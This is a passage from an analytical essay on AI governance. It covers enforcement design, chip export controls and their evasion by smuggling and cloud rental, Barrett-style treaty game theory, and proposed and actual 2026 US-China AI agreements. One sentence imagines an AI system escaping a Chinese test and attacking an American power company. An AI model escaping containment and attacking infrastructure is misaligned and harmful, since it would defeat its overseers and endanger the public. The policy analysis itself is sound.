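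Officials can also raise the value of staying by punishing fewer honest companies, since a company that risks being fined by mistake will accept less compliance cost before it leaves. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. The European Commission says it starts with technical talks with providers and uses formal powers if those talks fail. Its procedure for fines, in force since August 10, lets a company see the file and respond to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). These steps take officials' time, and a company that is cheating can use them to delay. A company that expects only a warning for its first offence also has little reason to avoid committing one. Leniency should therefore depend on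 the company reporting the problem before inspectors find it.

### Rules that follow effects

A company has less reason to move an activity abroad if the rule still applies there. A 1945 court ruling extended American antitrust law to agreements that companies made abroad, if the companies intended to affect imports into the United States and did so. Otherwise, companies could have avoided the law by meeting in another country to fix American prices. The EU later adopted a similar approach.

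Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American companies can't avoid handing data over to American authorities by storing it overseas. But the law gives some foreign customers a reason to choose a provider with no American ties. It can also make it impossible for a company to obey both American and European law, since European privacy law restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities. Congress allowed for agreements with other governments to reduce these conflicts, and the United States has made them with Britain and Australia.

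A rule of this kind only works if the government can enforce it against the company. The French privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022 for collecting photographs of people in France. It demanded another €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied. Clearview had no office in the EU, and regulators there struggled to make it pay. The Commission is in a much stronger position with OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell to millions of Europeans. An effects-based AI rule would bind such companies for incidents during testing abroad, but it would be hard to enforce against a laboratory that published its weights and earned nothing in Europe.

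### Inspection at the point of entry

Shipping companies have long been able to choose their own regulator. A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country, and some countries compete for this business with low fees and light supervision. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they inspect foreign ships in their own ports.

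Inspectors in port check ships against international safety and pollution treaties. They apply the same standards to ships from countries that never ratified those treaties, so a flag state can't offer an exemption by staying out. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban a ship they have detained repeatedly. They also share their records and inspect a ship more often if it or its flag has a poor history, so a careful owner who chooses a good flag saves time in port.

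Enforcing rules at ports costs less than policing every shipyard and ocean, and it doesn't need the flag state's consent. But it misses ships that never call at a participating port. Many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil under obscure flags avoid these ports, even though they sail close to European coasts on their way to buyers elsewhere.

For AI, the nearest thing to a port is a company that customers depend on to reach a model, such as a cloud provider, an app store or a large business that buys software for its staff. A government could forbid these companies to offer untested foreign models. Like port inspection, this would give a developer from a lightly regulated country no advantage over a local one. The rule would work on hosted services and on the honest use of open-weight models, but it wouldn't reach someone who downloads weights and runs them on their own hardware.

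### What chip controls restrict

Governments can also control the supply of advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train and run frontier models wherever they are based. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. If a country can't get them, a developer gains little by moving there, and AI companies already there have less to offer the developer's customers.

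Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export AI chips above a certain performance to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the thresholds a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below them. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to avoid delaying the processor. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the United States can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer. But in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to China.

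Smugglers get around the controls, though nobody knows on what scale. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

Renting advanced chips is simpler than smuggling them, because a Chinese company can use chips in a data centre abroad over the internet without bringing them into China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that there is no limit on how much a customer can rent this way, even of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, and that providers don't publish the amount. Any estimate is therefore rough, but ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China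 Morning Post report, puts the amount at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

They look very large beside what China has built. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the underlying numbers. It infers which buildings are running from signs such as spinning cooling-tower fans, then estimates the number of chips from the power supply and the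 chips' efficiency.

| Computing power | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 |
| DeepSeek's planned cluster of Huawei chips | About 78,000 |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.2 million |
| Foreign computing that China rents, 2026 | About 1 million |
| Foreign computing that China rents, end of 2027 | About 2.8 million |
| Three million H200 chips | About 3 million |

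The figure for Colossus 2 follows from the 7 percent estimate. The DeepSeek figure combines the company's reported plan to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026) with the performance Epoch AI assumes for the same chip at Horinger. The last row refers to the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

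If the rental estimate is even roughly right, Chinese companies can rent about twelve times as much computing power abroad as Horinger contains. A control on shipping chips therefore leaves open renting abroad, the exit that matters most to a developer that only wants to use the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for requiring cloud providers to verify who their customers are, as banks do. The American government could require this form of port inspection even of foreign cloud providers, as a condition of letting them buy Nvidia chips. Honest customers would lose some privacy, and a Chinese company could still rent through a front company.

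### Do the controls close an exit or pay for a rival?

Supporters of the controls can point to how far behind Huawei remains. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Other figures from Epoch AI suggest a wider gap of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. These gaps come from multiplying Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory (73-fold in 2026 and 11-fold in 2028) by its lead in computing power per gigabyte of that memory (nearly 3-fold, rising to 9-fold). The 25-fold estimate may be lower because it counts memory that Huawei bought before the ban. By any of these estimates, Huawei's output is at most a few percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent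 of Nvidia's output.

Critics reply that the controls guarantee Huawei its customers. Chinese developers would rather train on Western chips because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, as Epoch AI found. Without Western chips, they have to help fix that software. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade, because DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs and Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory to prove its chips work. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

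The trade is already producing results. In December DeepSeek published, free for anyone to use, the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which now handle a substantial part of its traffic. In a two-hour sample the system typically began its answer in about 0.28 seconds, though most of the input was text it had already processed and stored (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, presents the release as a way for other companies to avoid the slow work of adapting programs written for Nvidia. But the software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek can still use either company's chips.

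These results concern running finished models. Training is harder, and *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with it. A shortage of training chips makes it harder for a rival not bound by a safety rule to build a frontier model. But once someone has published a dangerous model, attackers need far fewer chips to run it, and controls on exports to China would hardly affect them.

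A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a country would import 100 units of computing power a year without controls. Under controls, its own industry makes 10 units in the first year and doubles its output annually, to 20, 40, 80 and 160. The controls reduce the country's supply for four years and increase it in the fifth. Over the five years it gets 310 units instead of 500, so the controls cause a substantial delay, but after that they no longer hold back its supply. This assumes that the industry would not have grown without controls. China was already subsidising its chipmakers before 2022, and Shan and Patel mention internal as well as external pressure to build a fully domestic supply. Critics can blame the controls only for the growth that would not have happened anyway.

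For the next few years, the evidence so far favours the supporters. Based on Epoch AI's memory figures, the gap in total output halves between 2026 and 2028. At that rate Huawei would need more than a decade to catch up, although a new way of stacking its circuits, planned for 2030, could shorten that time. The critics' case is stronger over the long run and for customers outside the frontier. If Huawei starts exporting in volume, countries that now buy from American suppliers will have an alternative, and Washington will find it harder to attach safety conditions to American chips.

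### Foreign availability

American export law has a test for whether a control has stopped working. Under the Commerce Department's regulations on foreign availability, the department should normally remove a control if buyers can actually obtain the item from a source outside the United States, at comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The president can keep the control if removing it would harm national security, and the government then tries to persuade the foreign supplier's country to restrict the item too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also states that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers sell the item widely.

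Huawei's chips currently fail the test because there aren't enough of them. In September the company shelved plans to sell them globally because it couldn't meet demand in China, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. By December it was offering overseas customers computing on the Ascend 950 through its cloud service, TechNode reported, so they can rent some of that power even if they can't buy the chips. Renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia doesn't count as foreign availability, because the chips are American. It is a gap in the control, which Washington could close by extending the control.

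The foreign availability test covers only what a buyer can get today, but a control may itself lead someone to build a substitute, as the American satellite controls did. An official who waits for proof of foreign availability will remove the control after it has created a competitor. It would be better to ask the same four questions about a future date, such as how good the substitute will be in three years and how much of it there will be, with the control and without it.

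A designer can ask the same questions before restricting a capability in closed models.

### Which tools to use first

A designer should begin by removing burdens that don't improve safety. Two ways to do this are to reduce mistaken penalties and to replace several overlapping rules with one strong national rule. Both changes allow stricter requirements at little public expense without giving anyone a reason to build a substitute, and little is lost if the changes turn out to be unnecessary.

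The next measure is to set conditions on market access, with duties based on where a model has effects and checks on the companies that bring it to customers. This should come before subsidies because it binds foreign and local suppliers alike and doesn't pay companies to do what they would have done anyway. It needs a market that developers are unwilling to lose. Developers would probably withdraw products from a small country acting alone, so such a country should adopt a larger neighbour's standard or act together with others, as the port authorities did.

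A government should turn to public contracts and limits on liability only after these measures, for developers that would still leave. The contracts cost taxpayers money, the limits reduce victims' compensation, and both are hard to withdraw once companies rely on them. The government should therefore offer them for a fixed period and only in return for precautions it can verify.

Controlling a scarce input should usually be a government's last resort. It hurts suppliers and customers who have done nothing wrong, and it becomes less effective as the other side develops a substitute. The exception is when weakest-link harm comes from a supplier that doesn't want the market, the contracts or the protection. The other tools give a government no leverage over such a supplier, so if it still depends on imported or rented chips, controlling them may be the only way to slow it down. The controls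 should then cover remote access from the start, and the government should use the years it gains to prepare defences or negotiate, because it can't count on having the same leverage again.

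## How to set terms for states that can refuse or quit

A government can fine a developer or shut it out of a market, and courts will back the government up, but no authority can do this to a state. A state can refuse to sign a treaty, and if it has signed, it can usually leave by giving notice. In December 2011 Canada announced it was quitting the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions. Canada's emissions were far above its limit, and its environment minister said complying would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect a year later, and Canada never paid that cost.

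States also have a reason to stay out that companies seldom have. If member countries stop a dangerous AI system from spreading, a country that did nothing is safer too, without sharing the burden. Economists call this free-riding.

### Why only a few states stay

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies what treaties can achieve when no third party can enforce them. In a simple version of its model, each state chooses how much effort q to put into preventing a shared harm. For AI, effort might mean inspecting laboratories or delaying risky training. Each unit of effort by any state is worth b to every state. A state's own effort costs it cq²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

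An outsider considers only its own benefit. At effort level q, another unit of effort brings it b and costs it cq, so it stops at q = b/c. The k members of an agreement also consider one another's benefits, so another unit is worth kb to the group and each member chooses q = kb/c. In a group of ten, each member makes ten times the effort of an outsider.

Suppose there are N states in all. Measured in units of b²/c, a member's payoff is the total effort minus the cost of its own:

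k² + (N − k) − k²/2

If it leaves, k − 1 members remain, each of them makes a little less effort than before, and the leaver makes only an outsider's effort. Its payoff is then

(k − 1)² + (N − k + 1) − 1/2

The second expression minus the first is what a member gains by leaving:

(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

A member loses by leaving a group of two, breaks even by leaving a group of three, and gains by leaving any larger group, so groups of more than three fall apart.

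The table gives the results for ten states when b and c are both 1.

| Members | Effort by each member | Total effort | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Gain from quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 52 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 31.5 |

Every state would be more than five times better off if all ten joined than if none did. But a state that quits the group of ten saves 49.5 in costs and loses only 18 in safety. Barrett's fuller models also suggest that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

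In the model, the prospects for agreement are better when only two states matter. If both join, each makes an effort of 2 and gets a payoff of 2. If one quits, the agreement ends and both drop to an effort of 1 and a payoff of 1.5, so neither gains by leaving openly. But a state that stays and secretly makes an effort of only 1 gets 2.5 until the other finds out. An agreement between two states therefore needs inspection more than a penalty for leaving.

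All this assumes that states are identical and care only about these costs and benefits. Real treaties often have well over a hundred members. Some states may join because they care about their reputation, but many treaties also require very little of their members.

### What would hold more states together

If members could make every outsider worse off by at least the gain from quitting, nobody would quit. The penalty needed to hold a group of k together is

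(b²/2c)(k − 1)(k − 3)

A state gains 4b²/c by leaving a group of five members, 31.5b²/c by leaving a group of ten, and 161.5b²/c by leaving a group of twenty. The gain for ten members is more than three times what each state would get with no agreement. The gain rises steeply because each member of a bigger group has to do more, and a state that leaves still benefits from the greater safety the others provide.

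Rewarding members would also work, but a threat uses no resources if every state heeds it. If some states ignore it, members have to carry it out, which may hurt them as well as the states they punish.

Negotiators can also ask each member for less, which can prevent more harm if it keeps more states in the agreement. Suppose the largest penalty that ten states can impose is 4.5, again with b and c equal to 1. If the agreement always requires the effort that is best for the group, it can keep only five members, because a group of six would need a penalty of 7.5. Total effort is then 30. If the agreement instead requires an effort of 4 from every member, however many join, a state that quits saves 7.5 in costs and loses 3 in safety. The penalty cancels this gain of 4.5, so all ten stay and total effort is 40.

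But an agreement can also be too mild to matter much. If states would choose an effort of 1 anyway and the treaty required 1.1, a state would gain only 0.005 by quitting. Nearly everyone would comply, but total effort would rise by only a tenth. Full compliance without any threat of punishment may therefore mean only that a treaty requires little change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moved states from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

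Whether an AI agreement should favor strict terms or wide membership depends on who can cause the harm. Chatbot fraud can come from anywhere, so a mild standard that a hundred countries accept may do more good than a strict one that five accept. Only a few countries can train a frontier model, so an agreement to limit that training could be strict and leave out most of the world at first, as long as it included every state that could do the training.

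### How the Montreal Protocol grew

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is one of the few demanding treaties that every country has joined. It phased out CFCs, refrigerator and spray-can gases that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most ultraviolet light. Barrett (1999) counts ozone protection among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma "in their primitive forms", but the treaty's designers changed the payoffs.

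The Protocol took effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it, so that no state had to go first. Members then stopped trading CFCs with outsiders, and later restricted imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Staying out therefore became harder as more countries joined, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with.

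China and India still held back. They expected to need millions of refrigerators, and richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the richer members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They promised $160 million over three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Payments like these work when states differ. Suppose joining costs a country 5 and brings it benefits of 2, but its participation is worth 10 to the other members. The country will refuse unless they pay it at least 3, and they gain from paying anything less than 10.

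The trade limits and the payments both applied to the countries that joined late, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the success. The problem was also easier than most. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. Few companies made CFCs, and they could soon sell substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret AI training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

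### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus tested a broader trade penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Club members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on everything they imported from countries outside the club. Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs made minimal emissions cuts. A tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region at a carbon price of $25, but at $100 even a 10 percent tariff didn't bring them all in.

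A modest tariff can benefit the countries that impose it by lowering the price they pay for imports. This makes the threat believable, since members can carry it out without hurting themselves. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders wouldn't retaliate with their own tariffs. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) agrees that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

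A tariff would work less well on a country that hopes to lead in AI. Suppose a country exports $500 billion a year to club members and would bear the full cost of any tariff. A 3 percent tariff would cost it $15 billion a year. If it thought refusing to limit its AI developers was worth $100 billion a year, the tariff would have to be 20 percent, twice the highest rate Nordhaus tried. Tariffs that high would also hurt consumers in the club. A small tariff could persuade countries with modest AI industries to join, but it is unlikely to persuade the United States or China.

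Barrett's alternative for the climate was a set of separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Governments could do the same with AI, with one agreement on reporting accidents, another on testing whether models help people make weapons, and a third on the largest training runs. A state that refused the third might still join the others. The danger is that every state joins only the easy agreements, leaving the most important one with no members.

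### Two proposals for AI

Researchers have drafted several international agreements on AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two other proposals explain in more detail why states would join. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries whose AI regulation meets a common minimum. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at everything. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers such AI likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods.

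| | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What members do | License frontier developers and large data centres | Ban the largest training runs, monitor medium ones and restrict some research |
| What a state gains | Access to members' markets and chips, and help with inspections | Assurance that rivals have stopped, security, and computing for permitted uses |
| What happens to outsiders | Members refuse their AI products and deny them chips | Export controls, then sanctions, then disruption of dangerous projects |
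| What remains if a major power refuses | Common standards and trade among the other members | A delay, perhaps of about six months if the United States stops alone |

Certifying countries rather than companies follows the practice in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can bar the airlines of those that don't from operating in the United States. Each member of the AI organisation would inspect its own developers, so governments wouldn't have to show their companies' secrets to foreign inspectors. A small country that couldn't afford its own inspectors could ask the organisation to inspect its developers.

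Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade limits a condition of certification. Normally, some government must be brave enough to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and each hopes another will do it. If every member had already written the limits into its own law, punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act to stop it. The drawback is that if one large market left, others could follow one after another.

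A 2022 study found that treaties linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, but the reason may be that states attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already intend to keep. Trade limits would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but can't tell from a car whether an engineer abroad used an uncertified AI model to design it.

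If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to give up American AI models and stop sending America parts for its chips. This would probably hurt them more than it hurt the United States, so they would be tempted to make an exception. If they exempted the country with the most frontier developers, the agreement would have little effect on frontier AI, though it could still raise standards for everything else.

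Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could start without waiting for the rest. This would be quicker, and it would strengthen those states' position in wider talks, because they could turn down a weak global agreement and fall back on their own.

MIRI's proposal would require much more. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of Illinois's threshold for requiring an audit. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval. Owners would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. The halt could last for decades, though people could keep using existing models.

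The proposal also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise make the limit on computing ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could do what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other state through benefits or pressure. If a country that stayed out tried to build superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the project. A draft treaty quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) would have each member assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent such work in countries that haven't joined.

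International law doesn't normally let a treaty impose duties on states that never accepted it. The argument for an exception is that one superintelligence project anywhere could endanger everyone. But a state that doubts the danger will see attempts to impose those duties as aggression, and coercing a nuclear-armed state could start a war. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that two claims in the argument for a ban are defended much less fully than the rest: that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe, and that states must adopt it now.

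Even an agreement between the two largest powers wouldn't last unless other countries joined. Scher and colleagues think the next country would catch up in a couple of years. They also wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### What the United States and China agreed to in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan to slow AI development (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He committed Anthropic to outside evaluators and proposed that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and speed. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

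*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

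Xiang is right that the terms are flawed. A penalty on outsiders gives a state a reason to join only if joining ends the penalty. American chip controls apply to China whatever it does about safety, so they give it no reason to accept a limit. They do make it harder for China to race, and Amodei may consider that more valuable. But if Washington wants to use the controls to get an agreement, it would have to say which ones it would lift and what China must do in return.

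Lifting export controls on chips is risky because China could take the chips and then quit the agreement. Rented computing would be a safer offer, since the United States could cut it off the day China left. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department instead further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in data centres abroad.

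The Toda Peace Institute objects that the coalition of democracies in Amodei's plan is too narrow for dangers this large, and wants the United Nations to start work on checking frontier AI before the next big advance. China's premier proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping called for global governance a year later. These calls show that China wants a say in the rules, but a country that is behind in AI gives up little by asking for rules that would bind the leading country.

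Xi visited Washington later in September. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

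These agreements are shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, because neither country has to delay a model, open a laboratory or give up a chip. Bessent said that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition, which may be why both sides could accept it.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese test and attacked an American power company, Washington might, without a warning, take it for a deliberate attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that China and the United States need a habit of talking before such a crisis. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A later agreement would need common tests, because neither country could otherwise show that it had met a limit.

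### Would either country accept a limit?

Many people in both countries think the race rules out any serious agreement. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that whoever first builds roughly human-level AI wins, because it can use that lead for strategic gain. If so, a state that holds back risks losing everything, and no tariff or payment could outweigh that risk. Even companies that warn about AI's dangers partly share this view. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months before Amodei's essay, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party.

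The opposing view is that a danger to both countries changes what each gains by racing. Suppose that getting far ahead is worth 100 to a state, that a disaster would cost each state 1,000, and that the disaster has a probability p if either of them races. If its rival stops, a state that races alone gets on average

100 − 1,000p

At a risk of 1 percent, racing alone is worth 90. At 8 percent it is worth 20, so a penalty or reward of a little more than 20 would keep the state in an agreement. Above 10 percent its value is negative, and a state that trusts its rival to stop will stop too. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as it does between developers.

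However high the risk, stopping first isn't worthwhile for a state whose rival will race anyway, because it would face the same danger and also lose the race. An agreement also requires both leaders to believe the risk is high. If one puts it at 20 percent and the other at 2 percent, the second still expects to gain 80 by racing alone. Evidence that both governments trust, such as results from joint tests, could therefore do more for an agreement than another warning from an American company.

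The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this view. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still worth having, because each test adds to the total fallout and the two largest sources had stopped. It would have been worth much less if one test by a country outside the treaty could have destroyed the world.

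The United States and China both acknowledged the danger of AI in 2026, but neither accepted a limit that would slow its own developers. The evidence so far favors pessimism about long-term cooperation between them, though scholars at Fudan University (2026) consider the prospects promising. Both governments might change their minds after a serious accident, as OpenAI changed its mind about California's law, so it makes sense to prepare terms in advance.

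The terms should take effect only once both countries have ratified them, just as the Montreal Protocol required ratification by countries accounting for two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals it controlled. They should cover only activities that each country can check for itself, since neither will rely on the other's word. They also have to allow for one country quitting, and that country can prepare before it leaves. Suppose it could train a dangerous model within four months of leaving, while its rival would need nine months to move staff and computers back to this work and train one too. With no notice period, the rival would finish five months later. If the treaty required at least five months' notice, and inspectors stayed until the notice period ended, the rival could use that time to catch up, and the country that quit would gain no lead.

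The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice to withdraw. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter option for AI, dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that quit might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the use of safe AI, and accepted that a country could break out sooner.

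## How to set and revise an AI safety standard under these limits

Even if two governments agree on a limit, each must still decide what to require of its own developers. A legislature can start with a standard that nearly every developer will accept and tighten it later. It can set a standard strict enough for safety from the start and accept that some developers will leave. Or it can first secure the means of enforcement, such as inspectors and control over market access, and then set the standard.

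### Three strategies

A light initial standard works best when officials don't yet know which precautions help. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, but that waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 responds to this dilemma by making developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while giving officials the power to check. A light standard also gives developers time to build data centres that they would be reluctant to abandon when the standard rises. But developers can foresee this, and some will invest elsewhere if they can't tell how far the standard will rise. They can also lobby against each increase, so the standard may never rise.

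It makes most sense to start with the full standard that safety requires when a weaker one would achieve little. Security that keeps out amateur hackers won't protect a model from a hostile government's spies, so a rule requiring only that may cost money without reducing the main danger. Some developers may leave over a strict standard, which is tolerable if their models are weak or few customers follow them.

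It makes sense to secure enforcement first when developers would accept a requirement only if their rivals had to meet it too. Anthropic said a pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show they had slowed down, according to Scientific American. But the public has less protection while a government builds an enforcement system, and a company can use the lack of one as an excuse. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think Anthropic was making "a genuine call to slow down".

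Suppose again that ten developers each cause 10 units of harm a year without a rule. A light rule cuts this to 7 for two years and then to 4 for three, and everyone stays. A strict rule cuts it to 2 at once for nine developers, but the tenth leaves and keeps causing 10. If the government first spends a year securing enforcement, each developer causes 10 units that year, and then all ten cut their harm to 2 a year.

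| Strategy | Additive harm over five years | Weakest-link harm over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Start light, tighten later | 260 | 26 |
| Strict at once, one developer leaves | 140 | 50 |
| Enforcement first, then strict | 180 | 18 |

The strict rule does best against additive harm and enforcement first does best against weakest-link harm, but both results depend on how long it takes to secure enforcement. With additive harm, enforcement first beats the strict rule only if securing enforcement takes less than six months. With weakest-link harm, enforcement first beats starting light if securing enforcement takes less than two years. If it takes longer, starting light is the best of the three because it at least keeps everyone under the standard.

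A legislature can also combine the strategies. If it applied the light rule during the year it spent securing enforcement, weakest-link harm would fall from 18 to 15. For additive harm, it could impose the strict rule at once and use the year to bring the departed developer back, which would cut the total from 140 to 108.

### Which requirements to impose first

Developers have little reason to leave over a requirement that is cheap to meet, but an expensive one works only if it applies to something they can't easily move or hide, such as sales in a large market. The table lists six requirements from cheapest to most expensive. The order is a judgment, because developers rarely publish what precautions cost them.

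| Requirement | Main cost to the developer | Easiest way around it | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Staff time | Write a vague plan | California, New York and Illinois |
| Incident reports | Embarrassment and legal risk | Read the definition of an incident narrowly | California, New York and Illinois |
| Outside testing and audits | Fees, staff time and some delay | Hire a lenient auditor | Illinois from 2028; voluntary under the White House Accord |
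| Evaluators inside the company | Exposure of secrets and mistakes | Limit what they can see | Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily |
| Strong security for model weights | Slower research and restricted access for staff | Publish the weights, or train under another government | Companies, to varying degrees |
| Delays | Lost lead and revenue | Use the model quietly inside the company, or move the research | Anthropic, for 14 days |

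Frameworks and incident reports cost developers little, and developers can't avoid them by moving offices if the duty also applies to sales. But a company can comply without becoming safer. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours. Shorter deadlines would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, which didn't meet California's definition of a reportable incident. Legislators could improve such a rule more by widening the definition, which would cost honest companies little extra.

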